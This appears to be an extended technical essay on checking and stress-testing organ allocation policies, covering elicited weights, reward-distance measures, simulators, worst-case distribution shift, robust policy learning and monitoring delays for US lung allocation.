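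Such an excess can come from a sensible rule. For example, someone might pick the option with more life years unless the options differ by more than 5 percentage points in survival on the waiting list, in which case they pick the one with higher survival.

| Option | Life years gained | Survival on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80% |
| B | 11 | 76% |
| C | 12 | 72% |

They prefer B to A and C to B, because survival differs by only 4 points in each pair, but they prefer A to C, because survival differs by 8 points.

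The heart study assumed that people order outcomes consistently and did not test this. Its second phase sorts outcomes with mergesort, a standard method that skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. Someone who has put A above B and B above C therefore never has to compare A with C during that sort. This reduces the number of questions but prevents the sort from revealing circular preferences, such as also putting C above A, so researchers would have to add some redundant questions to detect them.

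### Simulated respondents

Nobody knows a real participant's true weights, so researchers can test a procedure on simulated respondents whose weights they choose. They simulate the respondents' answers to the questions and compare the weights the procedure learns with the ones they chose. If the procedure fails on respondents who behave exactly as it assumes, it has a fault. Zilberstein and colleagues chose their combined algorithm based on simulations of this kind, using 20 random sets of weights for each target level of accuracy.

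The test is weaker evidence about real people, because simulated participants usually answer more consistently. With real participants, the first phase of the algorithm allowed for misjudgements of up to 0.01 in utility, but about 6% of the clear answers contradicted the fitted weights by more than 0.1. In the second phase, errors add up when the program combines several answers to rule out an outcome it never showed. The researchers capped the combined error at four times the error in a single answer, so an error of 0.01 per answer can become 0.04 of utility, and an error of 0.1 can become 0.4.

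Designers could make the simulated people more realistic by giving them the 26 fitted sets of weights and increasing the errors in their answers until those answers contradict the weights as often as the real ones did. If noise caused all the real contradictions, the gap between the fitted weights and those recovered from the simulated answers would be a fair estimate of the error in the real study.

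Some of the simulated people should also use thresholds, which break the assumption of linear utility, as some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did. If simulated people with thresholds also produced a validation score of about 76%, the score from real people would be no evidence that they don't use thresholds.

### Rerunning the choice with each person's weights

Averaging people's weights can hide disagreement that affects decisions only after conditions change. Suppose five people put weights of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on years of life, with the rest on survival while waiting. Under the old conditions in the earlier example, all five prefer (0.9, 0.5), which also scores highest under the average weight of 0.62. Under the new conditions, (0.6, 0.7) scores highest under the average weight, but the last two people prefer (0.8, 0.3). Designers who compared individual preferences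 with the average result only on current options would conclude that the disagreement was harmless.

The size of each person's loss matters, as well as how many people lose. The group's choice costs the person with a weight of 0.70 a loss of 0.02, and the person with a weight of 0.80 a loss of 0.08.

Zilberstein and colleagues published the spread of their participants' weights but did not rerun the choice for each person, though their results allow a rough version. Compared with the greedy policy, which is based only on life years, the optimised policy loses 0.11 life years per donor and a few transplants within the first year. But it raises transplant rates by 5.4 percentage points for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and 3.3 points for biologically disadvantaged ones, and hearts travel slightly less far. A person with weights of 0.6 on life years and 0.4 on survival would prefer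 the greedy policy by about 0.004. Some of the 26 participants probably put almost no weight on disadvantaged patients and would also have preferred the greedy policy, but each would have lost only a few thousandths under 2019 conditions.

Designers can also vary one weight at a time. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) studies how a public defender's office in California might allocate free rides to court. Its utility function includes a penalty for unequal spending between groups, and stakeholders choose its weight. Without the penalty, a budget of about $80,000 goes wherever a dollar raises attendance most. In a simulation that assumes everyone who gets a ride attends, that means spending $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. Raising the penalty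 step by step would show how many court appearances are lost as spending becomes more equal. The results depend on where clients live, so if they moved, the same weight could produce a different split.

This check shows whether disagreement among the participants affects the choice. It can't show who is right, and if they all share a blind spot, the choice will never change.

### Distances between objectives

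Researchers in reward learning have tried to measure the difference between two objectives with a single number. Comparing the reward functions value by value does not work, because functions with different values can lead to the same decisions. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. For example, a program could earn 5 points whenever a patient joins the waiting list and lose 5 whenever one leaves, and the best policy would stay the same.

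Gleave and colleagues' measure, called EPIC, first converts each reward function to a standard form without shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over a chosen set of steps from one state to the next, which the researchers call the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. It depends on the coverage distribution but not on how the environment behaves. In the two-objective example, utilities over yearly outcomes have no shaping to remove. The distance therefore depends only on how strongly the utilities under the true weights (0.6, 0.4) and the learned weights (0.7, 0.3) correlate over the coverage distribution.

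| Outcomes used for the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| The two old options | 1 | 0 |
| The two new options | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret even in untested environments, but the limit is proportional to a number K, which grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to situations the policy will encounter. If a policy always ends up in situations that make up 5% of the coverage distribution, K is at least 20.

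The researchers also built a flawed reward function designed to look accurate on the measure. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. With random exploration as the coverage distribution, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the best learned reward's 0.036. But a program trained on it scored −30.4, far worse than the −5.5 for the learned reward. When the researchers added an expert's routes to the random ones, the distance rose to 0.397, which made the flaw obvious.

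*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where the rewards are unreliable. It proposes a measure that accounts for how the environment works.

*STARC* defines measures that also remove differences between reward functions that the environment makes irrelevant, then rescale the functions and calculate the distance between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case, whichever two policies are compared. In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But estimates from samples can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the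 measure still ranked the reward functions in the right order.

STARC distances depend on the rules by which one state leads to another, though not on a choice of data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues see little difficulty in this, because analysts can use the rules of whichever environment they care about. In organ allocation, those rules include which donors appear and which offers hospitals accept. A distance calculated with 2019 records would therefore apply to 2019, and a designer worried about next year would need a model of next year's rules.

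The bigger obstacle for allocation is that all these distances need a reference to compare with, and nobody has the true utility for organ allocation. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances where the true rewards are available. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned functions with one another, since an objective that several methods or datasets agree on is more likely to be right. Transplant researchers could fit weights to two halves of their participants and measure the distance under several supply scenarios. A large distance would be a clear warning, but the distance could also be small because both halves share a flaw.

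As an alternative to distance, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) checks how similarly two functions rank a large and varied set of cases, including mediocre ones. The mediocre cases matter after a shift, when a case that once ranked fifth may be the best one left.

### A short test of agreement

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest set of questions that aligned programs would answer correctly and others would not. People would use it like a driving test, trusting a program only after it passed. They call a policy aligned to within ε if, from every starting state, its expected result is at most ε worse than the best possible, measured by the person's own reward function.

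The method relies on most questions being redundant. Suppose a person's weight on years of life is 0.6, and they have answered many questions that each compare two outcomes. Each question has a weight at which the preferred outcome switches. If the nearest switching points are 0.55 and 0.65, a program that answers those two questions correctly must have a weight between them, so it will get all the others right. The same principle applies with more objectives, and a standard calculation removes the redundant questions.

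In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues collected 100 preferences from a simulated person and reduced them to a six-question test that classified every program correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached only 72% accuracy. The likely causes, as in the heart study, are that real people make mistakes and may care about things the model does not include.

The test does not depend on a distribution of data as a validation score does, but it normally applies to one environment. Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough for every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever actions are available and whatever their effects. To use this result, the tester must be able to construct the two test environments and see everything the program would do in them. Designers of allocation software could do this by inventing donors and patients, although nobody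 could do it with a real hospital.

The test also assumes that the program is rational. Its biggest assumption is that the program describes the world with the same features as the person. A heart policy with no objective for children could pass every question about its six objectives. The test would be most useful for routine checks, for instance when designers refit the weights or replace a weighted sum with a language model.

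### What past allocations imply

The last check uses past decisions to infer how much weight the policy gives each group. A policy can favour a group because its members benefit more or because the policy gives their benefit more weight, and the ranking alone does not show which. If two groups of patients rank equally, but a transplant adds 10 years of life for patients in the first group and 5 for patients in the second, the policy is giving each added year twice as much weight in the second group.

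Blumenstock, Bjorkegren and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They assume that a household's place in the ranking depends, apart from random error, on

μ × (gain in consumption + λ₁ × gain in schooling + λ₂ × gain in health + C)

The welfare weight μ measures how much weight the policy gives to a given kind of household, λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much schooling and health count compared with consumption, and C is the value of taking part regardless of the results. The researchers first estimated what each household would gain, then found the values of μ, λ and C that best explain the ranking.

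The method has been applied to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. The programme enrolled 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and left 186 others until 2000, so the gains could be estimated by comparing the two groups. Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than similar non-indigenous households. But they also gained much more, and the ranking was consistent with a welfare weight 11.7% lower than that of other households (the 95% range is roughly 4% to 19% lower). If the programme had valued all households equally, it would have ranked indigenous households about four times as high as similar ones.

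Blumenstock and colleagues compared these results with a 2021 survey of Mexican residents. The welfare weights were broadly similar, though the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. The values placed on health differed more clearly. Residents valued preventing a day of illness in a young child at about 34% of a day's consumption per person, while the ranking was consistent with a value of at most 2%. Checking only which families ranked highest would have missed this difference.

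The method cannot distinguish a deliberate choice from a mistake. If officials had wrongly believed that indigenous households gained little, their ranking would look the same as if they had valued those households less. The method also assigns no value to any outcome the analysts leave out, and omitting traits can distort the weights on the others.

Organ allocation is also difficult because nobody assigns hearts at random, so benefit has to be estimated with survival models. If a model overstates what younger patients gain, the implied weight on those patients will be too low. Earlier studies that inferred weights from transplant records, including the revealed preference analysis for lungs and Hüyük and colleagues' study of livers, estimated how much each trait counted in practice. They did not separate patients' expected benefit from the value placed on them.

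The weights that a policy implies can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose that a new drug raises the second group's gain in the opening example from 5 years to 10. The unchanged ranking now implies that a year of life counts equally in both groups, although nobody chose that weighting. If people still want the second group's years to count double, the ranking should now put that group first.

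## How can a policy be tested and strengthened before conditions change?

The regret bound for wrong weights assumes that designers know what outcome each policy would produce. In practice they predict those outcomes from past records, so a policy with the right objective can still fail when conditions change. Before putting a policy into use, designers usually test it on records from after the period used to fit it, or replay past patients and donors through it in a simulator. Both tests catch faults, but each keeps some conditions fixed that a distribution shift would change.

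### Later records

Testing a policy on later records resembles real use, because designers fit a policy to past data and then apply it to later cases. In *Learning Potentials*, Zilberstein and colleagues fitted heart allocation policies to the first three months of 2019, with life years as the only objective, and tested them on the rest of the year. The best policy, which adjusts each patient's predicted gain with a neural network, beat the greedy policy in all nine test months, by an average of 22 life years a month. Grouping the published monthly totals by quarter shows that its lead shrank over the test period.

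| Test period, 2019 | Greedy policy (life years a month) | Neural network (life years a month) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 3,232 | 3,263 | 31 |
| July–September | 3,506 | 3,528 | 21 |
| October–December | 3,102 | 3,116 | 14 |

The patterns the network learned from the winter's records may have been going out of date. The decline could also be due to chance, because the lead varied from 2 life years in December to 40 in April. Researchers could find out by repeating the test from many starting dates, which would also show designers how often to refit the network. The test provides little evidence about how the network would handle a change in practice, since the allocation rules stayed the same throughout.

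Zilberstein and colleagues trained the network on extra, simulated histories to stop it memorising one sequence of events. Their program drew donors and patients at random from the first three months and gave them new arrival times. The simulated histories differ from the real one in the order and number of arrivals but have, on average, the same mix of blood types and illnesses. Designers could test a policy against a change in supply by making the program draw type O donors half as often.

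### Replay in a simulator

A simulator has to predict things the records do not contain, such as whether a hospital would have accepted an offer it never received. These predictions come from statistical models fitted to past behaviour, and those models can go out of date, as the policy can.

*The ETKidney simulator* (2025) describes a program for testing the rules by which Eurotransplant allocates kidneys in eight European countries. The program models refusals by each patient's doctors and by whole centres, because some centres regularly decline kidneys for all their patients. In January 2023 Eurotransplant introduced the virtual crossmatch, which uses a patient's recorded antibodies to predict whether their body would attack a kidney. The simulator appears to underestimate how many patients with such antibodies received transplants after that. Refitting the refusal models could correct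 this, but only with data collected after the change.

*Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* describes a similar weakness in the standard American liver simulator. Its refusal model comes from a period when hospitals shared livers less widely, so distance and refusal are closely linked in its data. If a new policy shared livers more widely and hospitals grew used to distant offers, the simulator could predict too many refusals. It also does not account for how many organs are available, though a hospital that expects few further offers may be less likely to refuse one.

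Some simulators also hold the flow of patients fixed. *Computational Eurotransplant kidney allocation simulations demonstrate the feasibility and benefit* used 2015 values throughout. The number of transplants stayed stable, but waiting times and the size of the list drifted steadily because each simulated year repeated the imbalances of 2015. This drift matters less for comparing policies than for forecasting, since it affects every version of the simulation. It could still distort a comparison if one policy performs better than another when the list is long. In *simKAP*, another kidney simulator, modelling both refusals and a changing waiting list gave the closest match to real data in almost all scenarios.

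Researchers usually check a simulator by comparing its results with history. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* did this over 11 simulated years and found close agreement on transplants and waiting list size. But agreement under the rules of the time is weak evidence that a simulator can predict the results of other rules. *The ETKidney simulator* acknowledges this limit, since its results could be compared only with those of past rules.

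A change of policy can test whether a simulator predicts well under new conditions. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) presents a new lung simulator that was fitted to 2017–2019, before the composite allocation score, and closely matches national data from those years. A harder test would be to run it with the March 2023 weights and see whether it reproduces the rise in transplants, the longer journeys and the fall in type O transplants. Shin and colleagues note that the older lung simulator, last updated in 2015, was released to the public as a black box. That makes it harder for outsiders to find a fault like the one that let candidates receive lungs of any blood type.

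### Why accurate predictions can still allocate badly

Designers also check the predictions a policy uses, for example by comparing predicted survival with actual survival. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy will allocate, because only some errors change who receives an organ.

Suppose 100 patients are waiting. Ten would gain 8 years from a transplant, ten would gain 6, ten would gain 4 and the remaining 70 would gain 2. A model predicts these gains correctly, except that it cannot distinguish the patients who would gain 6 years from those who would gain 4, so it predicts 5 years for all 20. The policy gives organs to the patients with the highest predictions and breaks ties at random.

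| Organs | Best possible total (years) | Expected total using the model (years) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| 20 | 140 | 130 | 10 |
| 30 | 180 | 180 | 0 |

The model's accuracy is the same in every row. With 10 organs, the allocation depends on how the model orders patients ranked near 10th, and it orders them correctly. With 20 organs, the allocation depends on patients ranked near 20th, whom it orders no better than chance. If the model had instead overestimated the gain of each of the 70 lowest-ranked patients by a year, its average error would be larger, but no allocation in the table would change.

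Past records may therefore not show how well a policy would work if supply rose. If only 10 organs a month had been available for years, few patients near 20th place would have received one, so there would be little evidence of how well the model predicts their gains. Some organs do reach patients that far down because hospitals refused them for patients higher up. But hospitals often refuse organs for a reason, so the ones that reach these patients may not resemble the extra organs that a rise in supply would bring. If supply fell to 5 organs a month, the order within the top ten would matter instead.

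### Searching for the worst shift

A better test measures errors by their effect on the allocation. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, use decision loss, the value lost by allocating on predictions instead of the truth. Let f(z, y) be the value of an allocation z when the true outcomes are y, and let z(ŷ) be the allocation that looks best under the predictions ŷ. In its simplest form,

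decision loss = f(z(y), y) − f(z(ŷ), y)

In the example with 20 organs, this is 140 − 130 = 10. It is a form of regret caused by wrong predictions rather than wrong weights.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with an emergency department that has a limited treatment. One type of patient has outcomes that are hard to predict but almost never needs the treatment. Another type has outcomes that are easier to predict, but these patients vary widely in how much they need the treatment. The shift that most reduces accuracy fills the department with the first type, which hardly worsens the allocation. A department full of the second type is more dangerous, even though the model makes smaller errors there.

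Their method searches for the change in population that causes the greatest decision loss. It has to treat people as groups, because patients who arrive on the same day compete with one another and tend to be similar. During an outbreak, for instance, one patient with a respiratory illness makes others more likely. The search can change the mix of people within each group and how common each kind of group is, with a limit on each change. It finds the most damaging mix for every group, then gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses.

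Finding the most damaging mix is difficult because the harm from adding one person depends on who else is present. Ren and colleagues proved that the problem has diminishing returns, so a standard step-by-step method can find a good answer, though it is guaranteed to reach only about 37% of the maximum. In tests on groups of eight people, small enough to check against a general-purpose solver, the method exceeded 80% of the solver's value in 87% of cases and 60% in all of them. The search can therefore understate the worst case, so passing it does not prove that a policy is safe.

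Ren and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with each state as a group. Their models predicted employment, income, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a simulated agency gave limited help to the people who seemed most likely to need it. They trained 300 models and measured, among other things, how many people in need received help and how equally help reached different racial groups.

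For models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the shift that most reduced accuracy caused, on average, only 14% as much allocation loss as the shift that was worst for allocation. An agency that tested only for accuracy would have underestimated its worst-case allocation loss by a factor of about seven. Each search was bound to find the more harmful shift by its own measure, so only the size of the gap is informative.

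The worst shifts also involved different people. The search for the shift that made help with unemployment most unequal gave more weight to unemployed non-white people and employed white people, all with high predicted risk. The model then helped the right people in the non-white group and the wrong people in the white group. The worst shift also varied with the allocation rule, such as when some people cost more to help than others. A designer who changes the weights in a policy should therefore run the search again.

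Census records include whether a person is employed, but in organ allocation the "true" outcomes in the search would be survival estimates, and the value f would be the learned objective, including any errors in it. The search also changes only how common existing kinds of people are, so it cannot simulate a new treatment or a hospital that behaves in a new way.

### Limiting the search to likely changes

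A search for the worst case that lets every feature shift often finds unrealistic scenarios. In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) found that usually only some features shift in real datasets. For example, 4 of 28 features changed between loans made before and after 2006. They therefore ask an expert to name the features likely to change and search only for shifts in those. The method assumes that people with the same features and treatment have the same outcomes as before.

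Researchers compared ways to estimate how a policy would perform after a shift, using a policy that sets doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and records of 5,528 patients. The policy scored 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one. It did worse for patients whose race was not recorded, so the researchers created test populations in which this group was more common. An estimate that ignored the change had an average squared error of about 0.1. An estimate that assumed the worst shift in all variables had an average squared error of about 0.7, equivalent to being off by about 0.84 on the 0-to-1 scale. Considering only shifts in race gave a smaller error than either.

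In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, death scored −1 and discharge from hospital +1. A treatment policy scored −0.04 with no shift, −0.94 under the worst shift when everything could change, and −0.66 when only the behaviour of patients' glucose levels could change. Singh and colleagues present the last figure as a more realistic estimate, but they did not compare it with the policy's actual score after a shift, so the experiment shows only that it is less pessimistic. In another test, on artificial data, allowing everything to change gave more accurate estimates than limiting what could change when the shift was large.

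Transplant experts could name donor blood types, donor ages or the share of patients with antibodies as things that might change. They might even foresee responses to the policy, but such responses would violate the assumption that outcomes stay the same, as happened when hospitals fitted more balloon pumps.

### Building a policy for the worst case

Designers can use the same idea to choose a policy. Distributionally robust policy learning looks for the policy whose worst result is best over a whole set of plausible populations. If U(π, Q) is the average utility of policy π in population Q, and S is the set, the aim is to

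choose π to maximise the minimum, over all Q in S, of U(π, Q)

The result depends on which populations the set includes. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, include every population within a distance ε of the one that supplied the data. The distance is the average amount by which people's outcomes and characteristics would have to move to turn one population into the other. ε is therefore the most that the average benefit of treatment can differ between the original population and any other in the set. If outcomes are measured in years of life and ε is 0.5, the set includes populations in which the average benefit is half a year smaller or larger.

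The ordinary best policy is provably already robust when outcomes can shift but people's characteristics cannot. The worst-case shift lowers every policy's utility by the same amount, ε, unless that utility reaches the lowest possible outcome. If ε were 0.05, two policies with utilities of 0.62 and 0.59 would fall to 0.57 and 0.54, and the first would still be better. The same holds if designers know how characteristics will change, for instance from a census, and reweight their data to match before choosing a policy.

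The result fails when characteristics can shift in unknown ways, because a small change can then move people across the line between treatment and no treatment. Adjaho and Christensen construct two populations of 12 equally large groups, some helped by treatment and others harmed. In both, treating only those who benefit gives an average utility of 1.5, compared with 0.25 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one. The people with the largest benefits and harms are far from the line in the first population and close to it in the second. With ε at 0.5, the selective policy still has the best worst case in the first population, but in the second it does worse than treating everyone or no one.

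A transplant policy would be fragile in the same way if patients with much to gain ranked only just high enough to receive an organ. A small change in a laboratory value, or in how hospitals record it, could then keep them from getting one. Designers could look for such patients before adopting a policy. But Adjaho and Christensen's theory covers policies that decide whether to treat each person based on that person's own characteristics, so designers would need a separate test for a change in the number of organs.

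Differences in benefit between patients who look alike in the data also make the worst case worse, even if their average benefit is the same. Since the benefit to any one person is unobservable, researchers can only calculate upper and lower bounds on this effect. Adjaho and Christensen suggest using the bounds as a stress test. If a policy does badly even on the optimistic bound, it would certainly do badly in the worst case.

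### Leaving close calls open

A policy can also abstain when the evidence is weak. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing between two treatments. The method uses half of the data to find the policy with the best estimated results and others that are almost as good. It modifies each of these others to abstain wherever its choice of treatment differs from the best policy's. It then uses the other half of the data to pick the best of the modified policies. The method scores abstaining as a coin toss between the two treatments, plus a small bonus p.

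This bonus is equivalent to protection against a shift in outcomes. Suppose that outcomes can worsen by a total of α across the two treatments. If a policy always gives the same treatment, the whole loss can fall on that treatment, so the average loss can reach α. If it chooses by coin toss, only half the patients receive whichever treatment gets worse, so the average loss is α/2. Maximising the worst-case average outcome is therefore the same as setting p to α/2.

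For example, suppose one treatment has an expected result of 0.60 and the other 0.54, with α at 0.10. Committing to the better treatment guarantees 0.50, while a coin toss has an expected result of 0.57 and guarantees 0.52. If the weaker treatment's expected result were 0.40, the coin toss would guarantee only 0.45, and committing would be better. Coin tosses help only when the difference between the treatments is smaller than α. Adjaho and Christensen found the ordinary policy already robust because they compared only policies that commit, all of which lose the same amount.

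Sawarni and colleagues also used abstention to improve an existing policy safely. Their program keeps the old policy's decision wherever the new one abstains, and adopts the combination only if a test on separate data shows an improvement with 95% confidence. In more than 2,000 runs on artificial data, it adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. It improved on the old policy more often than the alternatives did with at least 1,000 cases, but choosing the policy with the best estimate worked better with 500 or fewer. The 95% guarantee accounts for chance variation in the data but not for a later change in the population.

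An organ allocation policy cannot abstain by leaving the organ unused, but it could keep the current order for patients whose scores are nearly tied. This would limit the harm if the new scores proved wrong, but any fault in the current order would remain for those patients. Nobody has tested this on transplant records, and the theory models each patient separately, whereas changing the order for one patient affects everyone ranked below.

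### Allowing for uncertain preferences

These methods protect against changes in patients and outcomes but take the objective as given. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the worst-case idea to preferences. The study uses data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that runs a mobile health programme for mothers. In its simulation, health workers can phone only 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A language model reads an instruction such as "focus on young mothers and those with low incomes" and writes a reward function, which another program uses to decide whom to call.

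Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. The new method, DPO-PRO, assumes that the recorded preferences may be wrong. If judges prefer the first answer with probability q, it allows the true probability p to be anywhere that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

where ρ sets the size of the allowance. During training, it uses the value of p in this range that most contradicts what the model currently believes. Suppose that ρ is 0.1 and the model favours the first answer. A recorded preference of 0.95 then becomes 0.88, which is still a clear preference, but 0.55 becomes 0.39 and points the other way. The method therefore discourages the model from becoming confident about close calls.

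Earlier robust versions of DPO guarded against shifts in the whole dataset, including the instructions and answers. Kim and colleagues argue that this is needlessly cautious about instructions nobody would give. They also argue that designers can collect more instructions and answers, but that collecting more human judgements does not make those judgements consistent.

The test of DPO-PRO used 190 instructions and 9,500 pairs of reward functions, with a language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. One version also reversed each preference with a probability of 30%. The evaluation scored the resulting policies with reward functions written by people and measured how often GPT-4o mini preferred each policy to a reference policy. The table shows two of the four values of ρ tested.

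| Method | Reward, preferences as recorded | Reward, 30% reversed | Preferred to reference, as recorded | Preferred to reference, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Earlier robust DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

DPO-PRO earned 2–6% more reward than ordinary DPO with the recorded preferences and 1–3% more with the reversals. The judge's verdicts were mixed, and it preferred the reference policy to each policy in the table more than four times out of five. Every method also earned more reward with the reversals, and the researchers suggest that the added noise stopped the models from learning accidental patterns. The noise improved ordinary DPO by 4%, about as much as DPO-PRO did, so the experiment is weak evidence of robustness. Gemini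 2.0, a larger model that revised its reward functions after repeated simulations, earned more than all of them, with a reward of 6,073, but took longer as the number of mothers grew.

The results were clearer on a general collection of preferences about language models' answers. When 30% of the preferences were reversed, DPO-PRO's extra caution made its answers slightly worse. They beat the reference answers 33.3–35.2% of the time, compared with 36.2% for ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO was ahead by 1–2 points when 60% were reversed, but that is an extreme case in which most of the preferences are wrong, and 30% is a more plausible level of noise.

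No mothers or health workers supplied the preferences used for training, so the study does not show how the method would perform if human values changed. The study's idea would still suit organ allocation, where surveys could record how evenly people split on each question, so that a close split would influence the weights less than a nearly unanimous answer.

### Is worst-case design too cautious?

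Robust methods can give up a lot in ordinary conditions for a small benefit in rare ones. Suppose that policy A has a utility of 0.62 now and 0.50 if donation falls, while policy B has 0.55 now and 0.51 in that case. Maximising the worst case selects B, which gives up 0.07 now to gain 0.01 in a shortage. It selects B however unlikely a shortage is, although B is better on average only if the chance of a shortage is above 87.5%.

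One reply is to minimise the worst regret instead of maximising the worst utility. Policy A's largest regret is 0.01, in a shortage, and policy B's is 0.07, in ordinary conditions, so this rule selects A. Choosing B would give up 0.07 of utility in ordinary conditions to gain only 0.01 in a shortage. If A's utility in a shortage were 0.30 instead, its regret there would be 0.21 and the rule would select B, which would be better on average if the chance of a shortage was above 25%.

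The other objection is that the guarantee covers only the populations in the set. Singh and colleagues explain that a worst-case estimate is a safe lower limit if the set contains the population the policy will be applied to, and that choosing the right level of robustness is an open problem. A small set may leave out the real change, while enlarging the set too much makes every policy look bad. A set built from past patients also leaves out any response that the policy itself will provoke.

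Designers can use evidence to choose ε, the size of shift a policy should withstand. In Adjaho and Christensen's theory, ε also limits how far the average outcome without treatment can move, so transplant analysts could base it on past changes in survival on the waiting list. Designers can also avoid choosing a single value by plotting each policy's worst case against ε, as Adjaho and Christensen recommend. If one policy is best at every plausible value, the choice of ε doesn't matter. If the lines cross, the committee can see how large a shift would justify the more cautious policy.

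After finding the worst case, designers could still adopt policy A and prepare in advance a replacement to use in a shortage. How much caution they need depends partly on how quickly they could switch, because a policy that performs poorly in a shortage does less harm over two weeks than over a year.

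## How is a failure noticed once the policy is in use?

A replacement policy kept ready for a shortage helps only if someone notices when to switch to it. Some information about an allocation policy arrives much later than the rest, and the results people care about most tend to arrive last.

### How soon each signal arrives

For lungs in the United States, the delays come partly from reporting deadlines and partly from how long an outcome takes to happen.

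| What to watch | When analysts can see it |
|---|---|
| Who is waiting and who donates | At once |
| Removals from the waiting list | Almost at once |
| Who receives lungs, and how far the lungs travel | Within weeks |
| Deaths on the waiting list | Within 30 days |
| Whether staff followed the match run | After about two months |
| How long lungs spent without a blood supply | After up to 90 days |
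| Survival six months after the transplant | In the 18-month report |
| Survival five years after the transplant | From March 2028 |
| Whether people approve of the results | Only when someone asks them |

The deadlines for removals, deaths and match runs come from the OPTN lung committee's minutes of 17 November 2025. *Lung Continuous Distribution Three Month Monitoring Report* (Weiss, Weibel and Mupfudze, 2023) left out the time lungs spent without a blood supply because hospitals had not yet reported it for 41% of the new transplants. Changes in distance appeared much sooner, and by 23 June 2023 a working group knew that the median journey had risen from 180 to 355.5 nautical miles (OPTN, 2023).

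Five-year survival is the hardest outcome to monitor. It provided up to 25 of the original score's 100 points, but nobody can see whether patients transplanted under the score live as long as predicted until five years after it took effect. Analysts use shorter periods instead. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* records that six-month survival had not changed. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such measures give timely feedback but may conflict with the aim of gaining the most years of life.

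Hospitals' complaints can arrive early but may point to the wrong problem. Hospitals submitted 179 exception requests in the score's first three months, of which 121 concerned urgency and only nine concerned biological disadvantages such as blood type. Swanner reports that lung programme directors told a listening session on 25 July, 12 days after the committee had seen the figures, that the queue of type O patients was growing.

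### What a fall from 308 to 276 can show

Type O patients received 308 lung transplants in the three months before the score took effect and 276 in the three months after it. If transplants occur independently at a steady rate, the variance of a count is about equal to the count itself. The standard error of the difference is therefore the square root of the sum:

√(308 + 276) ≈ 24.2

(308 − 276) / 24.2 ≈ 1.3

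A difference of 1.3 standard errors or more in either direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so an analyst could not conclude from this comparison alone that anything had changed.

The same reasoning shows how long an analyst would have to wait. Suppose that the true rate falls by 10%, and that the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If N is the expected count in the first period, the fall of 0.1N has to equal 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power):

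0.1N = 2.8 × √(N + 0.9N)

N ≈ 1,490

At 308 transplants a quarter, that means about 14 and a half months of data from each side of the change. With one quarter of data from each side, the chance of detecting a 10% fall is about 25%.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because real transplant counts vary more than they would if transplants were independent events. In the 14 months before the new score, Weiss and colleagues recorded between 177 and 264 lung transplants a month, and the variance of those monthly totals was 2.4 times their average. If the swings affected all blood types alike, the variance of the monthly count for type O patients would be about 1.6 times its average, and noticing a failure would take about two years.

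Changes in deaths are even harder to detect. After the score took effect, 30 candidates died or became too sick for a transplant in three months. At that rate, detecting a 10% rise would take about 14 years of data on each side of the comparison, and even a 50% rise would take about eight months. The fall from 52 to 30 was detectable in a single quarter (at 2.4 standard errors) because it was large.

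Other measures show changes sooner. At the November 2025 meeting, members of the lung committee wanted another three to six months of data before changing the score. That would have been long enough to judge whether staff were following the match run more closely, but it would have revealed very little about deaths. Detecting a fall from 15% to 10% in the share of lungs allocated out of sequence takes only about 680 transplants in each period, or roughly two and a half months' worth.

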